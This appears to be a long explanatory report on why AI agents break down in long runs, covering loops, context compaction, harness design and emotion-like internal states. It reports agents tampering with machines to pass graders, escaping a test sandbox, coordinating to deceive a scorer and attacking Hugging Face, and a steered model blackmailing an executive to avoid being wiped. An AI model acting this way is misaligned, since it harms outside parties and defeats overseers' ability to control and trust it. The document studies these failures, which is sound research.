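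The statistical evidence for locking comes from one model, GLM-4.5. Luo and colleagues measured the entropy of its output (−Σ *p* log *p* over the possible next tokens), which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. The median entropy fell as the runs went on. This would happen if the agent were locked into a wrong idea, but also if it were learning the right rules or writing more and more routine tool calls. Telling these apart would require comparing runs that went well with runs that went badly.

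Luo and colleagues also argue that length is the main obstacle, because GLM-4.5's score on the grid fell from 34.4 percent with one hidden rule to 5.62 percent with five. These are percentages of the maximum score, and the maximum grows by 20 points with every rule. Converted back to points, the scores are:

| Hidden rules | Score (percent) | Maximum points | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 20 | 6.9 |
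| 2 | 14.1 | 40 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 9.37 | 60 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 7.03 | 80 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 5.62 | 100 | 5.6 |

The agent earned the same number of points whether the task had two, three, four or five rules, equal to a bit more than a quarter of one rule per run. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show that length was to blame, because the agent's score didn't fall as the task grew.

A separate test of GLM-4.5 is more persuasive. Allowing the model more steps didn't reliably help, and in the genetics environment it did best with 25, the smallest allowance. Clearing its history near the context limit and having it reread its notes worked better than letting it continue. Clearing the history both shortens the context and removes old habits the model could copy, so either could explain the improvement.

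### What the summary leaves out

Clearing or summarising the history also has drawbacks. According to *Slipstream* (2026), harnesses now routinely compact the history, often well before the context is full, to avoid the decline that comes with length. An agent's history may therefore be summarised many times during a long run.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents keep following a standing rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. The agent received the rule, did a series of unrelated tasks, and then got a request that would break it. The seven models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, they broke them in 30 percent of cases.

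The missing rule explains the change. Chen had other models judge whether the rule was still in the summary in 81 cases. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 40 percent of the 63 cases where the summary left it out. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60 percent of the time when Chen removed it from a summary by hand, and never when Chen put it back. Which model wrote the summary also mattered. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7 percent of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's.

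To test whether length was responsible, Chen gave GLM-5.1 the uncompressed history, and it broke no rules. That history was only 5,900 tokens long, so the result is only weak evidence about very long runs. The summaries were also deliberately short, and as Chen cut them from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent. The harness protected rules in the system message from compaction, and those rules were not affected. Repeated summarizing made the problem worse, and after four rounds the agents broke the rules 78 percent of the time.

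Chen didn't test whether agents form false beliefs about their environment, which is different from forgetting a rule. But a summary could omit a fact that explains an obstacle as easily as it could omit a rule. If it leaves out that network access is off by design, the agent will have to guess why its downloads fail.

Results on long, realistic tasks are more reassuring about the agent's work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three leading models on jobs such as reproducing research papers. For the two models with context windows of a million tokens, compacting earlier made no measurable difference. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse on one benchmark when compaction came earlier, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect on another. On average, the first summary left out about a third of one benchmark's rules against cheating, and later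 summaries left out more. The paper's explanation is that the goal in these tests never changes and the agent's progress is saved on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary omits. It can't recover a rule that was written down nowhere else, nor could it recover an observation it made once and never saved, such as the time of day when a delivery arrived.

Summaries can also add unsupported reasoning. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 prompts that agent systems use to request summaries and found that most call for decisions and next steps as well as facts. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no source in what the environment had returned, and each compaction generated it anew. In most failed runs, the agent followed a particular entry in the summary. Agents in successful runs presumably follow their summaries too, so this doesn't prove that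 the entry caused the failure, but it does show how a guess can come to look like part of the record.

### Months of notes

Notes that an agent keeps between sessions carry the same risk for longer. In the ten-day run by Nijkamp and colleagues, the agent kept track of its work through 47 context resets. A rule required it to give the source file for every number in its notes so that the next session could check it. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its notes that buttons were broken but left out the details of the clicks that had led it to that conclusion.

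The Village's harness starts a fresh session every 40 actions, so Gemini never had months of transcript in its context. Information passed between sessions mainly through its notes, but also through the chat and whatever it had published. These are a much better explanation than context length for why it believed for so long that the system was faulty or hostile.

The notes don't explain everything, though, since Gemini went on reporting its misclicks as bugs even when they contained the correction of June 2026.

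## Why do agents repeat themselves instead of stopping?

Copying explains how one mistake leads to another, but not why a run continues long after it has stopped being useful. Gemini wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reread files until it had used all 250 of its steps. This can only happen if the model keeps choosing the same words or action and neither the model nor the harness ends the run sooner.

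### How a loop gets stronger

Temperature controls how a language model chooses its next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely one (greedy decoding), and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues studied loops in open reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a loop begins, the model's probabilities look fairly normal. With each repetition, the model gives the same text a higher probability of coming next, so the loop gets harder to leave.

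One possible reason is that training texts include a few very long repetitions. Pipis and colleagues tested this on a small model trained from scratch to navigate a branching map. When all the training examples were ordinary routes, the model's tendency to return to the start stayed roughly constant during a run. The researchers then changed one example in a thousand to a route that went back and forth endlessly between the same two points. The model still behaved normally at first, but after it had returned several times, the probability of returning again climbed towards 1.

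A short calculation shows why so few examples are enough. Suppose one text in a thousand repeats itself forever, and in every other text the chance of a further repetition is always 30 percent. A perfect predictor given these figures would start by putting the chance of a repetition at about 30 percent. Each repetition is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely in an endless text as in an ordinary one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the text is endless by 3.3. After five repetitions the predictor would put the chance of another at 50 percent, and after ten at 99.6 percent. These predictions are correct given the text, which does look like one that repeats forever, but they don't account for the predictor having written the text itself.

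The effect on a long run depends on the chance of leaving the loop. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of leaving at every repetition, the share of runs still looping after *n* repetitions is 0.7ⁿ. That is 2.8 percent after ten, and every run gets out in the end. If the chance of leaving halves each time, from 30 percent to 15 to 7.5 and so on, the share still looping is

(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.075) × …

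This product levels off at about 0.51, so about 51 percent of runs never leave.

| Repetitions | Still looping, if the chance of leaving stays at 30% | Still looping, if the chance halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 55% |
| 5 | 17% | 52% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 51% |

The halving is only an illustration, and a real agent's chance of leaving the loop may fall faster or slower. If it stopped falling at 1 percent, every run would eventually leave, but that would take about a hundred more repetitions on average, and the run might hit its step limit first. In the right-hand column, more than 90 percent of the runs that ever leave have done so by the third repetition. If loops in real agents strengthen at a similar rate, there is little to gain from waiting for a looping agent to recover by itself.

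### What starts a loop

Growing confidence keeps a loop going once something else has started it. Pipis and colleagues gave models problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30 consecutive words or word fragments appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37 percent. Most models also looped more on harder problems. One small model looped in 51 percent of its attempts at the hard problems and 13 percent at the easy ones.

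The same small model had learned by imitating a larger one, QwQ-32B, but it looped in 30 percent of its responses, compared with 4 percent for QwQ. A perfect imitator would loop as rarely as the original, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from imperfect learning. They describe two ways imperfect learning can cause loops.

In one, the model can't work out the right next step, but it always has an easy alternative, such as restating a fact or starting over. Suppose the training examples take the right step with probability 1 − *p* and the easy one with probability *p*. If the model can't tell the right step from the others in a set of *n* that look equally plausible, the best it can do is to divide the 1 − *p* among them. The easy step keeps its full probability, so under greedy decoding the model chooses it whenever

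*p* > (1 − *p*)/*n*

If the probability of starting over, *p*, is 30 percent and three plausible steps split the rest evenly, each step gets only about 23 percent. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option, the model then keeps starting over, although its training examples did so less than a third of the time. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. On a map with five branches, their small model reached the goal in 5.48 percent of attempts under greedy decoding, compared with 20 percent for guessing a branch at random, because it mostly went back to the start without choosing one.

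Something similar happened in a real transcript. The problem paired twelve letters into six two-letter words and asked for the probability that the alphabetically last word contained a G. The smaller model, which had been trained to imitate QwQ, got stuck restating how each pair was sorted. Given the same text up to the start of the final loop, QwQ carried on and made progress. So the text alone didn't force the loop, and the smaller model was also less able to find the next useful step.

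A loop can also start when no step is hard. In another version of the map, all five branches were equally good, and the model learned to give each a probability of about 20 percent, with small errors. These errors persisted from one visit to the next, so under greedy decoding the model kept returning to the same one or two branches and reached the goal in only 44 percent of attempts. Adding a little randomness to the choice raised this to about 99 percent. Copying the last choice can't fully explain the persistent errors, because the branch the model ranked second also tended to stay the same, even though greedy decoding never takes it. In a real transcript of this kind, a model repeatedly reached a contradiction, restarted its analysis and made the same mistake.

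Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced looping in every open reasoning model they tested, and most providers recommend a setting high enough to avoid it. But the researchers call a higher temperature a stopgap. When the right step was hard to learn, their small model still gave it too little probability, so it took routes about 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

These loops occurred inside a single chain of thought, and the models were much smaller than those behind today's leading agents. An agent also gets a tool result after every action. A new result might break the pattern, but an unchanged screenshot or identical error message adds another repetition to the context. Some agent behaviour does resemble risk aversion. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro could always post "I will wait", whereas working out why a click had failed was hard. Likewise, rereading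 a file is easier than deciding how to repair it. Nobody has measured the probabilities in those runs, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### Missing the end of a task

Agents also repeat themselves because they don't notice that they have finished. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published MAST, a taxonomy of how systems of several cooperating agents fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists repeating earlier steps without progress as the most common failure in MAST, at 15.7 percent. Failing to recognise that the task is complete accounts for 12.4 percent, about twice the share for stopping too early (6.2 percent).

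Repetition can be common in failed runs without causing the failures. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the same taxonomy to newer models, runs with Gemini 3 Flash contained repeated steps in 71 percent of successes and 59 percent of failures. Seeing a repeated step would therefore multiply the odds that a run failed by 59/71, or 0.83, a slight decrease. Agents naturally return to places they have been when they check their work or explore a system, and this is harmful when they learn nothing from going back.

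Repetition can also do damage by using up resources, sometimes an agent's whole budget, even if the agent never says anything false. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers' comments on another taxonomy of agent faults suggested the need for a clearer category for exhaustion caused by the agent's own behaviour, including repeated actions, unnecessary tool calls and runaway loops.

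### A harness that always says "continue"

An agent can also recognise that it should stop but have no way to do so. A harness for unattended work may treat a reply with no tool request as a pause and prompt the model to continue. This happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Vending-Bench after it declared its business closed. The run could end only when the messages or money ran out.

In such a harness, the model has to write something every time. Its last refusal stays in its context, followed by another request to continue. If it refuses again, the context contains both repeated requests and repeated refusals, which makes further repetition likely. This may have contributed to the run in which o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages without a working tool call. Giving the agents a tool for closing the business would be a simple way to find out how many of these breakdowns were attempts to stop.

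A harness can restart an agent repeatedly and still have rules for stopping. In the ten-day run by Nijkamp and colleagues, a clock woke the supervising model, which could set the length of the next pause, and a small program skipped the wake if nothing was due. Every experiment had an early-stop rule and a resource limit before it began, and the model had to apply the rule each time it woke. If the model failed, another program restarted it from its saved notes, but stopped doing so after repeated restarts. With these rules, an agent already stuck in an experiment didn't have to judge for itself when to abandon it.

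### Rewards for not giving up

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewards successful attempts. If the grader gives 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, an agent that gives up gets 0, while one that continues gets *q* on average, where *q* is its chance of eventually passing. Since *q* can't be less than 0, giving up never scores higher on average than continuing. If the grader also gave *s* for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, stopping on such a task would score higher whenever *s* was larger than *q*. But the grader would have to identify impossible tasks accurately, or training would also teach the model to quit hard ones.

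The value of *q* includes every way to pass the grader, even cheating. On an impossible task, honest attempts add nothing to *q*, so only cheating can earn a reward.

OpenAI described training tasks of this sort in its technical report on a security incident in July 2026. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't access. OpenAI says it hadn't meant the task to be impossible. The agent reasoned about it for a long time, then tried and failed to get around the restriction. Another agent had to give a social media post an exact "updated" time, but the interface had no control for setting one. The agent did this by tampering with the machine, and the grader rewarded it.

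OpenAI reviewed the models' chains of thought afterwards and found that agents probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the model that later caused most of the trouble. The rewards may have taught them to do so, or they may have found more ways around obstacles because they became more capable during training. The trend alone doesn't separate the two causes.

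### Tasks that no model had solved

That model drove the incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which agents in an internal cybersecurity test got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows what capable agents may do when they have an impossible task, a lot of time and no good way to stop.

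The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Before the incident, 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but many of them found an improvised message board and used it to discuss their work. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93 percent came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

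A task that no model has solved may still be possible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, about 70 more than the number OpenAI's models had never solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had obtained some flags in a way the test's creators didn't intend.

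OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than those in its products, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find and use the message board. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had released to the public.

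Impossible tasks were only part of the cause. OpenAI later found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they use ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the original instructions aren't public. METR says the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. It is unclear whether the instructions included a way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI has since said it is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely.

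The agents didn't look for such a way out themselves. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none in which an agent tried to. One agent that considered it wrote, "We can notify? No user."

### A check that did not exist

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score, according to METR, but many kept working for days instead.

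The agents kept going because they misunderstood how they would be scored. Some had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, which says that an agent must use the intended flaw as well as submit a correct flag. They concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents had already met the real stopping condition without knowing it.

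The agents' belief was reasonable because it came from a published description of the test and agreed with the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had much weaker grounds for believing in its network blockade. The agents' information was correct, but it described a different version of the scorer.

The obvious way to test the belief was to submit a flag, but submitting ended an agent's run, so an agent that passed could not tell the others. Waiting carried no penalty until the budget ran out. An agent that valued only its score would therefore have had a reason to keep looking for a safer answer, even if it thought the check was unlikely to exist.

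Agents also passed the belief to one another. The agent that started the main message board had judged its task impossible. About ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave it its notes and explained that the board already had a way to produce flags, but that the scorer was strict about how an agent obtained them. The new agent later coordinated much of the effort to deceive the scorer.

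Agents that had seen a flag obtained in the wrong way called themselves "poisoned". They expected the scorer to find the evidence in their transcripts, so they saw their own prospects as worthless. Other agents then urged them to join experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help everyone else. One agent that still had a very large budget decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Its reasoning followed from its belief that it was poisoned, but that belief was false, and it could have passed by submitting the flag.

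### Capable agents with a purpose

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. To find out why they joined, the investigators sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that had done so during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

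- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials that they could share.
- 21 wanted to help the other agents.

The agents left their sandbox to get a better score on a test. None of the seven motives METR lists is a wish to escape.

OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while METR considers the search for information about the scorer more important. The two accounts are fairly close, since most of the agents were looking for both, and a record of another agent's attempt could help with either. The counts are rough because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long transcripts. They had AI agents do most of the reading and had no time to check the labels carefully. The reading agents ran on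 GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing.

Even with that caveat, these agents were not confused the way Claude was when it reported a $2 fee to the FBI. They divided the work, agreed on signals for holding or vetoing an action, and recruited volunteers for experiments. They also weren't in a loop, because they kept changing their methods and made progress towards goals they had set themselves.

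The agents were wrong about many other things too, but they often corrected themselves quickly. When their computers began resetting for no obvious reason, some agents blamed a lack of memory. Others reported resets on machines with plenty of free memory, and the theory lost support. One agent predicted when the next wave of resets would come, and others abandoned that idea when the prediction failed. They then set up automatic logs to collect better evidence. They had no comparable way to test their belief about the scorer, and good reasoning couldn't correct it during the run because the decisive evidence arrived only afterwards.

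METR found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of the agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it.

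Most of the runs ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' judgement. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended them, but doesn't know which. The next day, Hugging Face blocked the remaining agents. One of these found that a service it had been using returned only errors, guessed that too much activity had overloaded the service, and decided to wait for it to recover. It apparently mistook a deliberate block for an ordinary fault, which is the opposite of the mistake Gemini 2.5 Pro made.

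## Why do stuck agents write about prisons and despair?

In Vending-Bench, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got stuck after misjudging a delivery, but only Gemini wrote about possibly being trapped in a "digital prison". Confusion alone therefore doesn't explain the talk of captivity.

### Three accounts

The simplest explanation is that the model is continuing a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as roughly a character in a story that the model generates. During pretraining, the model learns to simulate many characters by learning to predict a vast body of mostly human text. Post-training, which turns the model into a product, brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Fiction has many stuck and lonely machines, so a transcript in which a machine fails for hours and nobody answers may already read like the middle of such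 a story.

Another explanation is persona drift, in which a long or stressful run moves the model away from the Assistant persona and it starts to speak as some other character. The model may also have internal states that work like distress or desperation and shape its actions as well as its words.

| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Continuing a story | Models write this way even before post-training, and changing the training text changes the language |
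| Persona drift | Internal signs of the Assistant weaken as the strange language appears, and restoring them removes it |
| Distress-like states | Something inside the model registers being stuck, and altering it changes what the model does, even if the wording stays calm |

The accounts overlap, since a character in a story can be desperate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the same argument, gives distress at getting stuck as one example of the human-like things that assistants express.

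### Stories about machines

Training text about AI affects how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on varying amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

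That experiment concerned misconduct. Tice and colleagues did not test the story account directly, which would mean removing stories about trapped machines from the training text and then counting pleas for rescue. The vending transcripts do hint that fiction plays a part. In Backlund and Petersson's run with the digital prison, Gemini offered to write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine, and its later third-person narration also reads like fiction. But o3-mini was presumably trained on plenty of fiction too, so the story account explains where the words come from better than it explains which models use them.

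### Does the Assistant persona slip?

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a ghost and a hive, and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role they averaged the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The axis is the difference between two averages:

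*v* = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean activation in the other roles)

A reply's position along *v* shows how Assistant-like the model is at that moment. The researchers also steered the models by adding or subtracting some of *v* while the models wrote. When they steered Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant, both began writing mystical, poetic prose. Qwen, when asked its name while playing a debugger, said it was called C-17 and prayed to the god of the code.

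Moving in that direction can therefore make a model's style theatrical. Lu and colleagues tested whether models drift that way without steering by having other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models drifted in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of an AI's own nature, but stayed near the Assistant when helping with code or writing. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in the change since the previous reply.

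The model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said, which is some evidence against the idea that strain builds up over hours. An agent with no task left, whose harness keeps prompting it to continue, no longer gets the bounded technical requests that kept these models from drifting. It may drift for that reason, but this is a guess, since the experiment included no agents with tools.

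Lu and colleagues could also hold a model near the Assistant by setting a minimum position, τ:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer of the model, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is its position along the axis, with *v* scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5, the formula adds 3 units of *v* to an activation at position 2 and leaves one at position 7 unchanged. On prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers, applying the formula cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four ability tests. The three models tested were much less capable than the leading models and did not reason before answering.

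Real coding sessions come closer to the runs in question. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 of them from 29 volunteers. At chosen points they copied a session, asked the copy something unrelated, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy so that the question couldn't disturb the work. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The measure of drift is

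drift = (mean score after meaningless filler text) − (mean score after the real session)

The filler matched the session excerpt in length and layout, so length alone can't explain a gap between the two. On one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.3 points.

The drift was mild. For example, a model might say it had no preferences after filler text but name Python after a real session. Models still scored near-perfectly on questions about identity, and none of the questions measured despair. The drift was present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards, and excerpts from unrelated sessions caused about as much of it. Across 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points. These results don't suggest that a model's character wears down over a long run.

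The size of the effect is also uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores showed an average drift of 0.165 points in Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges differed on whether the average was above zero. In addition, most of the 23 models were reading a session that Claude had written, not one of their own. In a later extension, drift varied widely among newer models, with 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6.

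A reminder of about 78 tokens brought scores back to near the maximum on almost all the models. But the reminder included the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which almost gives away the answer to a question about favourites. Persona drift could still explain the prison talk, but there is little direct evidence for it from agent runs.

### Despair after repeated rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found a reliable way to produce despair. They gave nine models from seven families a question or puzzle and rejected every answer, usually with a neutral message telling the model to try again. Many of the puzzles had no solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored about 4,000 replies per model for expressed frustration on a scale from 0 to 10.

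In the eight-turn conversations, more than 70 percent of runs with Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or more). The figure was under 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and some of its replies degenerated into capital letters and rows of sad faces.

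The model families also differed in tone. Gemma wrote about struggling and taking a deep breath. Gemini called its own performance "unacceptable" and "inexcusable" but stayed coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote nothing stronger than "ugh" and "argh", and GPT-5.2's writing stayed almost entirely technical. Because the models complained about failure rather than confinement, the experiment explains Gemini's outbursts in Cursor better than its plea as a "trapped AI".

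Soligo and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by comparing base models, which have had no post-training, with the finished versions. Base models can't reliably hold a conversation, so the researchers gave every model the opening of a reply to continue. From a neutral opening, finished Gemma introduced strong frustration in 6 percent of continuations and base Gemma in 2 percent, while finished Qwen and OLMo never did. The three base models were broadly similar. Pretraining had taught all of them to write despair, as the story account predicts, and post-training made it more common in Gemma and rarer in Qwen and OLMo.

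The researchers couldn't see Google's training data, so they don't know which part of post-training is responsible. They also had no base version of Gemini to test. The openings came from Gemma's own replies, and although Claude had reworded them, they may still have suited Gemma best.

Soligo and colleagues largely removed the tendency from Gemma using only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers to number puzzles. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. Replies scoring 5 or more fell from 35 to 0.3 percent, including on unrelated subjects, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Training it on calm replies alone had failed. The retrained model rarely started a spiral, but it often couldn't get out of one, which matters for long runs. When it had to continue a reply that was already very distressed,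 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or more.

### Similar setbacks, different voices

The AI Village shows a similar contrast between the Geminis and the steadier Claude agents over a much longer period. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe Gemini 2.5 Pro complaining that its environment was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than those of the other agents. Gemini 3 Pro, which joined later, called its tasks "Operations" and its inbox a "war of attrition". When checks showed that its supposed bugs were its own errors, it wrote in its memory that it had debunked the bugs itself.

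The two Geminis could read each other's messages, so the newer one may have picked up some of its style from the older one. But Soligo and colleagues' conversations started with no notes and no other agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still reproached itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gloom therefore probably didn't all come from its notes. The notes better explain the hostile adversary, which has no counterpart in the puzzle experiments.

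Post-training changed Claude's tone as well. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that it strengthened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of brooding and gloom and weakened those of playfulness and spite. This could be why Claude's complaints are so subdued, although the researchers didn't test that. Some other versions of Claude were not subdued. An earlier one reported its vending fee to the FBI, and a later one blamed a demon for a wrong answer in training. "Claude" and "Gemini" are each a series of models with different training, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

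### What desperation does

To measure these signs, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They can use the resulting emotion vector to detect that emotion in the model's activations or to steer the model.

The readings rose when the model was stuck. In a programming task with a test that no legitimate solution could pass, the "desperate" vector grew more active with each failure and fell once the model found a cheat that passed. The "panicked" vector became active when an interface froze or seemed broken, as Gemini often reported in the Village.

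Steering also changed what the model did. On seven impossible programming tasks, it cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70 percent when steered strongly towards it. In another test, the model handled a company's email and learned that an executive who planned to wipe the model was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 72 percent of runs when steered towards desperation and in none when steered towards calm. In one of the runs steered towards desperation, it wrote, "It's my only chance to survive."

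These results support the third account, but researchers dispute what the vectors represent. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to identify the emotion in similar stories using static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context. This method identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 percent of the time, against 8.3 percent for guessing. Success at identifying a story's emotion is therefore weak evidence that the model has a general concept of that emotion. The objection doesn't apply to the steering results, which showed that the emotion vectors changed the model's behaviour. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that there is strong evidence for emotion concepts in these models, but not for complete artificial emotions.

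In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) proposes that the vectors track situations instead. People describe an agent with narrowing options in the language of desperation, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick up that situation too. Her main example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model tries to prove something unprovable. The desperation reading rose during honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. Readings for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

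Peiris considers this odd for an emotion, because the model had achieved nothing. It seems less odd if the model thought the proof was correct, since people are often pleased with wrong answers. Her proposed test is better than her example. It would run both the emotion vectors and a second Anthropic tool, which picks out features such as concealment, on the same episodes to see whether the vectors miss what drives the behaviour. If Peiris is right, steering a stuck agent towards calm might improve its tone but leave it just as likely to cheat.

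Steering is also artificial. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research and concluded that naturally arising states are weaker than steered ones. The researchers then tested Gemma 3 27B using only rejection, without steering. After seven rejections or seven neutral replies, the model got a chance to break a rule, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved in 65 percent of cases after rejection and 49 percent after neutral replies, and nearly all of the increase came from reading the answer key.

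Internal readings of frustration and desperation predicted this misbehaviour, but only modestly. An increase of one standard deviation in either reading multiplied the odds by about 1.31, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 percent. When the researchers steered Gemma towards desperation, misbehaviour fell by 4 percentage points, about the same as when they steered it in a random direction. The steering was slight, so this is only weak evidence that desperation plays no causal role. There is good evidence that rejection makes Gemma more likely to break rules, and that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation has the same effect. But nobody has yet shown in a single model that a setback changes the internal state and that this change then causes the action.

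### Why displayed reasoning is weak evidence

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because the wording often disagrees with the internal readings. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation, it cheated on a programming task while writing calmly and methodically. When they reduced its calm instead, it cheated while writing "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment, a judge's score for the frustration in Gemma's replies didn't predict whether it would break a rule, although the internal readings did. A model can therefore misbehave after writing calmly, or sound distressed without going on to misbehave.

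Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a second model summarised the agents' reasoning in the Village. The displayed reasoning of both Geminis became more relaxed at around the same time, which supports their suspicion, since two agents with separate memories are unlikely to change mood together. If a second model did summarise the reasoning, a reader can't tell the summariser's habits from the agents', and the breezy tone doesn't show whether either agent was in a state like distress.

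### Could such states matter morally?

Whether a model can be harmed is a separate question from what it writes and does. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo, David Chalmers and others argue that there is a realistic possibility of AI systems being conscious, and that their interests would then matter morally. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that an AI might have wellbeing even without consciousness. Soligo and colleagues write that reducing Gemma's distress could become a moral duty if its outputs reflect real internal states, but they don't claim that it suffers. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply subjective experience.

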